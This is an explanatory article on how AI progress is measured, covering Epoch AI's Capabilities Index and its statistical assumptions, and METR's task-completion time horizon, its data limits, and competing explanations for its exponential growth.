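Epoch AI published these values using data from 1 September 2026. It fits one straight line to record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first group gained 6 points a year. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, though analysts dispute whether progress itself sped up in 2024.

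GPT-6 Astra later set a record of 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, more than the trend before Astra predicted. The September line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from about 164 to 174, so the new record would be at the interval's upper edge.

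But the new figure may not be comparable with the September table. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a change to how the index is estimated, intended to give better-justified uncertainty ranges. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174 but GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. Subtracting 126 from 174 could therefore mix two versions of the scale.

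Older editions also give different scores. In an earlier one, built from 147 models, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at 144.3, almost 6 points below GPT-5. In September 2026 o3 scored 147.1, only 3 points below GPT-5, although the definitions of 130 and 150 had stayed the same. Part of the change may come from how the two editions treat a model's different settings, since the earlier one listed each setting separately.

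Averaging over subjects also hides differences in what models are good at. Lee gives Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one of software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so an index with more programming tests could put it first. The two models tied on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models.

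Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81 per cent of the variation on average, so a single number captures much of what these tests measure.

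### Epoch's case for equal steps

Epoch AI says in its documentation that absolute ECI values are meaningless but that the scale is linear. In theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. If so, a change in the slope of the trend would indicate faster or slower progress. Other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

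Some evidence supports the method. The fit doesn't use release dates or figures for computing power, so the straight trend isn't built in by assumption. The index also tracks METR's time horizon, a separately built measure expressed in minutes. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 per cent of the models that METR had tested, then checked the relation on the rest. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. But the agreement holds only after taking the logarithm of the minutes, so it doesn't show whether equal steps in capability correspond to equal steps in minutes or in their logarithms.

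Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step seem less impressive, or that sparse data had made the estimates for early models unreliable. *General capability*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, and that equal intervals need not correspond to equal differences in impressiveness or anything else.

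### How the link function sets the spacing

The three-unit gap between P and Q followed from the logistic curve, not from their scores alone. A clipped linear link provides a simple alternative. It assumes that the score rises in a straight line with capability until it hits 0 or 100 per cent. If both curves have the same slope at 50 per cent, they convert scores into capability as follows:

| Gain in score | Logistic link | Clipped linear link |
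|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 units | 0.9 units |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 units | 1.5 units |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 units | 0.4 units |

The last of the three gains is the largest on one scale and the smallest on the other. Ho and colleagues found that the two curves fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the clipped linear, so the fits don't show which curve is right.

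*General capability* treats the choice of link function as a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. When many benchmarks overlap, most of the information comes from the middle of each curve, where the candidate functions nearly agree. Changing the function would affect the gap between two neighbouring models more than the overall trend.

The links between old and new tests are more open to error. In the data behind the three mathematics tests above, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored between 82 and 92 per cent on GSM8K and between 1 and 7 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME. Those scores lie near the ends of the curves, where a large difference in capability changes the score very little, so they give only a rough estimate of how much harder the second test is. The full index includes other benchmarks that help link the two, but Ho and colleagues think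 their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, for which they had few high scores.

The essay also replaces each model's ECI with its rank among all the models, which discards the spacing between scores. The ranks correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores, and the chart looks much the same. The essay concedes that this is not a devastating result, since any fairly even spread of scores would correlate well with its own ranking. But it does show that a measure can correlate highly with the ECI and still be a bad measure of progress. Rank is a bad measure because a company that releases a hundred small upgrades raises the top rank by a hundred, while releasing only the last of them would raise it by one.

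### Tests built to separate the latest models

The ECI does not depend on the release schedule in this way, but it depends on which tests people build. Designers want benchmarks that today's models neither fail completely nor pass easily, and they drop those that no longer distinguish the best models. *General capability* argues that this selection could distort the scale.

Suppose capability rises by one unit in one year and by half a unit in the next. If the tests used in the second year have twice the slope, the log-odds of success rise by the same amount in both years. An analyst who ignored the slopes would report steady progress even though the rate of progress had halved.

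The ECI does estimate slopes, and in principle this solves the problem. If two models lie one unit apart according to the old tests, and their log-odds differ by two on a new test, the new test must have a slope of 2. But this inference works only if every benchmark follows the same logistic curve apart from a shift and a stretch. If scores on the old tests flatten out near the top in some other way, the fit will give the wrong distance between the two models, and therefore the wrong slope for the new test.

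The essay's author compared the fitted slopes of older and newer benchmarks to see whether the tests had changed. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as discriminating on average as earlier ones, and about twice as discriminating without the penalty on large values. Many of the new tests covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest, so adding them may have tilted the index towards the latest models' strengths.

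These figures don't prove that the scale is distorted. The 2024 dividing line is arbitrary, and the author looked up some of the benchmarks' release dates by hand. The newer tests may really be better at distinguishing between AI models, and the statistical model may correct for that properly. Most of the data also come from recent AI models, which score near the ceiling on very easy tests and near the floor on very hard ones. That alone could make those tests' slopes look shallow. The comparison shows that the tests have changed, but not how much of the trend is due to the change.

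### Stricter and looser models

A stricter version of item response theory, the Rasch model, gives every question the same slope. Taking log-odds of the formula with α = 1 gives C − D, so for models P and Q on any question,

log-odds(P) − log-odds(Q) = (C_P − D) − (C_Q − D) = C_P − C_Q.

Each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every question, regardless of difficulty, just as a fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. The unit therefore has the same meaning everywhere on the scale, whichever questions the tester picks.

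Once slopes vary, the difference in log-odds becomes α(C_P − C_Q). A one-unit lead then multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a test with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a test with a slope of 2, so a unit no longer means a fixed change in odds. Existing tests are far from meeting the Rasch condition that all slopes be equal. For a mathematics index, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted a slope to each question and set its penalties so that 95 per cent of the slopes fell within a factor of ten of the median.

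Somebody could select AI tests with nearly equal slopes and check on fresh data that the Rasch model holds. Success would give equal units for the ability to answer those questions, but not for mathematical or programming ability. The essay also repeats an objection from Joel Michell, who doubted that psychological attributes are quantities at all. If questions discriminated perfectly, so that every AI model above a threshold passed and every one below it failed, the results would only rank the models. The intervals in a Rasch scale depend on models sometimes failing questions they could have passed. The essay suggests that these failures may be informative if ability really is a matter of probability, but they could also be noise.

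Mokken models instead relax the assumptions. They require only that a more capable model never has a lower expected score, so each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape. This suits the variety of real benchmarks better, but the data then yield only an ordinal scale, which ranks models without measuring the distances between them. Suppose a curve f_b for each benchmark b predicts scores from capability C. If we replace C with C′ = g(C), where g is any strictly rising function, and replace each curve with f_b(g⁻¹(C′)), every prediction stays the same, but the distances between models can change.

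The ECI falls between Rasch and Mokken models. It lacks the Rasch model's constant unit of log-odds, and its intervals depend on assuming a common curve, which Mokken models don't assume.

### IQ and tests for different school years

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The comparison is sound because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks. A single number can therefore summarise a person's or a model's performance reasonably well.

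IQ has the same trouble with intervals. In the classical method, testers rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Going from 85 to 100 takes a person past 34 per cent of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2 per cent. Both steps are 15 points because the testers chose that curve. Modern IQ tests use item response theory, as the ECI does, and get their spacing from a link function instead.

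A closer parallel is linking school tests across ages, which psychometricians call vertical scaling. Eight-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so researchers connect their tests through questions shared by neighbouring year groups. According to *General capability*, different methods of linking can make the scale compress or spread out as children get older. Whether the same children seem to learn faster or more slowly over time may therefore depend on the method, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

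The ECI has to link its tests with much less data than a good human test provides, which may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The index treats each of its roughly fifty benchmarks as a single question and covers about two hundred models, most of which have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Researchers could collect more data, because AI models don't get tired and can be reset and retested as often as researchers can afford.

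### Reading a straight ECI line

A straight ECI line is compatible with exponential growth, because it implies that the log-odds of success on any fixed benchmark rise steadily, so the odds grow exponentially. The growth rate differs between benchmarks. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, ECI rose 20 points in a little under fourteen months. Over that period, the odds of solving an OTIS Mock AIME problem rose about 90-fold, doubling roughly every two months, and the odds of solving a problem in FrontierMath's first three tiers rose about 30-fold, doubling in a little under three months.

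The line is evidence against the claim that models have stopped improving at the kind of work these benchmarks test. Successive leading models have kept scoring higher on problems that earlier ones failed, and the index can still measure this improvement long after GSM8K stopped being able to. Large gaps on the index are also easier to trust than small ones. Only a very strange link function would make the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 smaller than the gain from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, which was less than a point.

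Small changes in slope are much harder to interpret, because they could come from the models, the choice of tests or the way the tests are combined. Researchers could check this by running old and new models on the same large bank of questions, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of difficulty, without regard to which models they separate. That would remove the effect of changing tests, but researchers would still have to choose a link function.

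## The length of task an AI can complete

Epoch AI's index puts easy and hard tests on one scale by using models that were tested on both. METR's time horizon instead uses a scale of how long tasks take skilled people. A task that takes a programmer ten seconds and one that takes ten hours can both be placed on that scale before any AI model has tried them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which METR usually reports as the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

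A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes, or run all night and fail. The 50 per cent is the model's chance of passing a task of that length, and half-finished work counts as a failure.

### Timing people on the tasks

In 2019, GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph. No existing test could measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, for a total of 170 tasks.

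| Set | Tasks | Human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as working out from examples how to convert data between two formats (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Research engineering in machine learning |

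METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it relied on its researchers' estimates. It treated every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score people reached in about that time.

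### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. METR then fits this curve to the model's passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon and σ is the logistic function used in Epoch's index. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50 per cent. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates h and β separately for each model, and t does not depend on the models, so testing a new model leaves the horizons of older ones unchanged, though it can change their ECI scores.

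Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the model's 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. The same calculation gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Human time | Chance of success |
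|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

In general, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern, with 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days.

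The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Average success across all models falls fairly steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, and that logarithm explains about 80 per cent of the variation. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks, so each doubling may not represent the same gain in ability.

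Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The line's slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI lengthen every model's horizon together.

### The record from GPT-2 onwards

The values below come from METR's tests. Kwa and colleagues reported those for GPT-2, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported those for the later models. The last column divides the months since the release of the model in the previous row by the number of doublings.

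| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | 9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, though the pace varied a good deal from step to step.

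In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of its measure with more tasks. It found that the time horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. The first rate amounts to 17-fold growth in a year, and the second to less than fourfold. But a trend fitted to two years of frontier models rests on few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven such models when they tried a similar fit in 2025, and said they had little confidence in it.

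METR also corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 and a half hours to 12.

We can check the two rates against a model that came out after the original study. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would have brought the frontier to about 5 hours by February 2026, and doubling every 89 days would have brought it to about 18 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 lies between the two, but its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it doesn't exclude either rate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

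To see what made longer tasks possible, Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed attempts by two models. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 repeated an action that hadn't worked in 12 of its 31 failures. o1 did this in only 2 of its 32 failures, though it gave up too early in 16. The two sets of failures aren't directly comparable, because o1's came on harder tasks, but the difference fits the idea that a model needs to recover from its mistakes to finish a long task.

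### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the original tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and the estimate depends on how METR extrapolates the curve.

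If the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model passes 60 per cent of them, its horizon is about 26 hours with a slope (β) of 0.6 and about 41 hours with a slope of 0.3. With few failures near the top of the range, it is hard to tell which slope is right, so a small change in the results can move the estimate by a day.

The data were already thin in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only six tasks in the original set took people between two and four hours, and most of these were cybersecurity contests that require breaking into a system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. The post suggests that Claude's developer, Anthropic, may have been cautious about teaching hacking skills, and that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests. Companies have a motive to do this. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*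 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to beat each other's scores.

Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the problem by raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger set was enough for only a few months. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR warns in its running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result therefore shows that the horizon kept growing, but not whether its growth sped up or slowed down.

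### How much depends on the human times

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, thinks human time is the wrong measure. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed. One task, to write software that matches payments across currencies and time zones, has a 3,000-word specification and took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

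Marcus and Davis's objection has some force, because a task can take people a long time for different reasons. Copying out a telephone directory takes days but little thought. Finding the one wrong assumption in a proof may take a good mathematician an afternoon, and most people would never find it. The best answer to the objection is that, on average, the time a task takes people predicts fairly well which of METR's tasks models fail. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI.

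In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin accuses METR of timing a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and of being less open about this than about its other limitations. The sample was unusual, since Kwa and colleagues report that most of the people they timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

METR also tested how much a task's measured length depends on who does it, using a small set of changes to its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. On this evidence, a one-hour horizon based on the times of newcomers to the code would be about 3 to 12 minutes if based on the times of people who know it.

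This is a serious objection to reading a horizon as "two hours of a software engineer's work", but it matters less for the growth rate. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and on a logarithmic axis the line would move up without becoming steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much more uncertain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, even if they worked for hours, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

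Errors that change with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had guessed how long a human would take. The horizon on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators' guesses were too low compared with the time METR's contractors needed, especially for the easiest problems, and this made the weaker models' horizons too short. For example, if two models released a year apart have true horizons of 10 and 40 minutes, the horizon doubled every six months. If low guesses cut the first horizon to 5 minutes, the doubling time appears to be four months.

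METR's own times might contain an error of this kind. ErnestScribbler notes that if more skilled people did the harder tasks, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. If the right figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 24 hours instead of 12, for example, the horizon would have doubled about every four months since GPT-4 instead of every five. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

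### Why 50 per cent

When Claude Mythos Preview's result appeared, some commentators worried that it had "broken" the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50 per cent, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if it required 80 or 95 per cent. He considers unreliability the central weakness of current AI and argues that a chart based on a 50 per cent success rate does nothing to address it.

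He is right that 50% is too low for many uses, since a payroll program that fails half the time is useless. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and the gap between the two can be wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, then a record, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio of nearly 11 to 1 implies a β of about 0.4. The model had got better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, so a plot of 80% horizons alone would have shown no progress from that release.

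The stall didn't last. Naam, who criticises extrapolations from METR's chart, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80% series has also grown exponentially, from a few seconds in 2020. Marcus's criticism therefore affects how to interpret any one model's horizon, but the long-run growth rate doesn't depend on the choice between 50 and 80 per cent.

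Nobody knows whether that holds at 95 or 99 per cent. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence. If a model attempts twenty short tasks and one has a faulty marking script, the model can't score above 95 per cent, however good it is. At 50 per cent, a single bad task makes little difference. METR therefore has a good reason to measure at 50 per cent, but that doesn't make a 50 per cent success rate good enough for customers.

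The people METR timed succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about half. Some attempts may have failed only because the person ran out of patience, so this isn't quite a human score of 50 per cent. But it does suggest that passing half of the tasks is a better result for an AI than it sounds.

The 50 per cent figure also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. A model with a two-hour horizon could pass half of the two-hour tasks every time and never pass the other half, or it could pass each one on half of its attempts. The first model is more useful to someone who can learn which tasks it can do, and the second to someone who can easily check its work and try again.

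### Tidy tasks and tasks that need judgement

All of METR's original tasks have automatic scoring, and nearly all can be done alone, with plenty of resources and little penalty for a mistake. METR itself listed these differences from real work, as Witkin acknowledges. He thinks they are so serious that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

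To find out how much the tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or whether its surroundings changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

This counters the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks, but it doesn't show much more than that, because even the messiest task in the set had to be one that a program could mark. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a much slower trend on the work that would have to be automated to replace software engineers. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on research work is only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

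METR partly addressed these criticisms on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported new evaluations of publicly available models, focusing on skills that would help speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), retelling a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially on work that a program can check.

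The results on tasks that need judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a program can recognise. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, since people may disagree about whether it was good or find out only years later. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the models' failures didn't surprise him.

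The evaluation-design result shows that the models tested were not yet good at this kind of work, but it does not show how quickly they are improving. As on other tests where models score zero, they could be making progress below the threshold, and grading the designs more finely would help to reveal it.

Timing people on very long tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Having five professionals each complete a three-month task would take 15 months of it, and some of them would probably fail. METR relied on estimates for some of its original tasks, and will have to do so more as tasks get longer. SWE-bench Verified shows that relying on estimates can affect the trend. If estimators overstate the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons will appear twice as long as they are, while older models' horizons won't change.

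### Minutes as a vertical axis

Time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a time horizon has doubled, which isn't the case for an ECI score. Minutes are also equal units of time, but each added minute doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in ability.

Task length also has no upper limit, but any set of test tasks does, so METR has to keep adding longer tasks at growing expense. The set can only bracket the horizon if some of its tasks are longer than the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach tasks twice its current length in four months and tasks eight times its current length in a year.

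The time horizon is, in one respect, less dependent on the models tested than Epoch's index is. People determine how hard each task is, so a new model can't change the scale. But METR still has to choose the tasks, and it can choose only those it can set and mark.

The relation between task length and AI's consequences is the least certain part. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a point at which AI could have very large effects. They reasoned that a new employee often needs about that long to learn how a company works and begin to be useful. They expected models to reach it around mid-2029 at the long-run rate, and possibly by 2027 at the faster rate of 2024 and 2025. However, a month-long task in METR's sense is one that an outsider can do from written instructions. An employee's second month is valuable because of what she learned in the first, and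 a test that gives every task to a newcomer doesn't measure the value of that learning.

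## Why task length grows exponentially while test scores rise steadily

The time horizon has grown exponentially, but the percentage of METR's tasks that models solve has risen more steadily. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that questioned the ECI's intervals also plotted this percentage for each model. It rose in a roughly straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper one afterwards. The logarithm of the time horizon was nearly linear in this percentage, so the horizon doubled with about every six percentage points gained.

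A comment under *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved 66 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, solved 75 per cent. An optimist can describe these results as a near tripling of the length of task AI can do, while a sceptic can describe them as a gain of nine percentage points from a year of soaring investment.

### Six points per doubling

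Most of this relation follows from the range of METR's tasks, which take people between one second and 30 hours. Going from one to the other takes 16.7 doublings. Suppose METR had spread its tasks evenly over those doublings, with as many between one and two minutes as between one and two hours. Suppose also that a model passes every task shorter than its horizon h and fails every longer one. If t_min is the length of the shortest task, the model solves

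share = (log₂ h − log₂ t_min) / 16.7.

Doubling h then adds 1/16.7, or 6 percentage points, wherever the model started. Real models don't have such a sharp cut-off, but on METR's S-shaped curve, the longer tasks a model passes roughly balance the shorter ones it fails, so the result changes only near the ends of the range.

This means that we hardly need to know which tasks a model passed to estimate its horizon. The post's author re-estimated the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a single fixed slope, and recovered the exponential trend. The author suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential almost by definition. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve and still found an exponential. The employee attributed the trend to the logarithmic spread of task lengths and the roughly linear rise in scores,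 given that models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

This doesn't mean that METR's choice of tasks created the exponential growth in task length. If METR had used one task of each length from 1 hour to 30 hours, a model with a two-hour horizon would solve about 7 per cent of them, one with a four-hour horizon 13 per cent and one with an eight-hour horizon 27 per cent. The percentage would then grow exponentially too. The number of tasks at each length strongly affects the percentage but, in principle, has little effect on the horizon. The task length that models can handle doubles at a steady rate instead of rising by a fixed number of minutes, and this still needs explaining.

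The relation also bends at a score of about 25 per cent, where models have passed most of the single-step tasks that take people seconds and are starting on longer ones. The essay suggests that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, which might account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Combining the two kinds of task also means that, oddly, passing more short tasks can lower a model's horizon. In the essay, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed cut its horizon by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

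### How human time grows with difficulty

The essay's own explanation is that the exponential comes from the people METR timed. Psychologists who record how long people take over test questions find that the times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A common formula, written here with base-2 logarithms, is

log₂ T = d − a + random error,

where T is the time taken, d is the difficulty of the question and a is the person's ability. An extra unit of difficulty doubles everyone's time, and an extra unit of ability halves a person's time on every question. If we measure T in minutes, a task of difficulty 6 takes someone of ability 0 about an hour and someone of ability 2 about a quarter of an hour. At difficulty 9, the same two people need eight and a half hours and two hours.

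Now suppose that each year's best AI model can handle tasks one unit more difficult than the previous year's best could, and that the tasks at the limit take people one hour, then two, then four, then eight. On this reading, each doubling of the time horizon reflects the same gain in ability, and the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

This fits some ordinary comparisons. An adult remembers seven times eight immediately, while a child may have to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an afternoon, but we would not usually call the student a hundred times better at mathematics. METR's data also fit, since the times different people took on the same task were roughly lognormally distributed.

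If the explanation is right, a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. A task that takes one group two hours would take a more able group one hour and a less able group four. The explanation also predicts that horizons will grow exponentially on almost any test where scores rise steadily, once somebody has timed people on the questions. A child who progressed steadily from times tables to a mathematics degree would have an exponentially growing horizon too. That makes it harder to treat METR's curve as evidence of something peculiar to AI.

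The main weakness is that difficulty is only one of the things that make a task long. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three-fifths as hard. METR's tasks are more alike, but still vary a great deal. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from its length and found that a sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for AI models as typical tasks about 22 times as long. The formula can therefore hold on average but be a poor guide to a particular task.

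### Errors that add up

Another explanation is that long tasks give a model more chances to fail. As in all-or-nothing scoring, suppose that one failed step ruins the whole task. If each step fails with probability q, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 0.693 / q.

A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693, so dividing the error rate by ten makes the chain about ten times longer.

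Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data without needing to say what a step is. He assumed that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), with h = ln 2 / λ,

where λ is the failure rate. The 50 per cent horizon h is a half-life, as with a radioactive atom, except that the clock counts human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

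This explains why a model that can do an eight-hour task may not have a sixteen-hour horizon, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each eight-hour task, it has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both.

If developers halve the failure rate every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months at both 50 and 80 per cent success, which matches what METR found. This also explains the steady rise in test scores. Ord's curve, plotted against the logarithm of task length, keeps its shape and shifts right as h grows, so each doubling again adds about six points on evenly spread tasks.

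In the psychometric explanation, longer tasks are harder because their steps are harder, whereas in Ord's they are harder because they have more steps of the same difficulty. Most real tasks probably differ in both respects, and the horizon curve alone can't separate the two effects.

### Why the failure rate would keep shrinking

Under Ord's formula, an exponentially growing horizon implies an exponentially shrinking failure rate, which also needs an explanation. Sourbut (2026) proposes one in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* He treats the time a task takes a human as a rough count of the distinct subtasks it requires. The failure rate is then the share of all such subtasks that a model can't yet do, and a longer task is more likely to include at least one of them.

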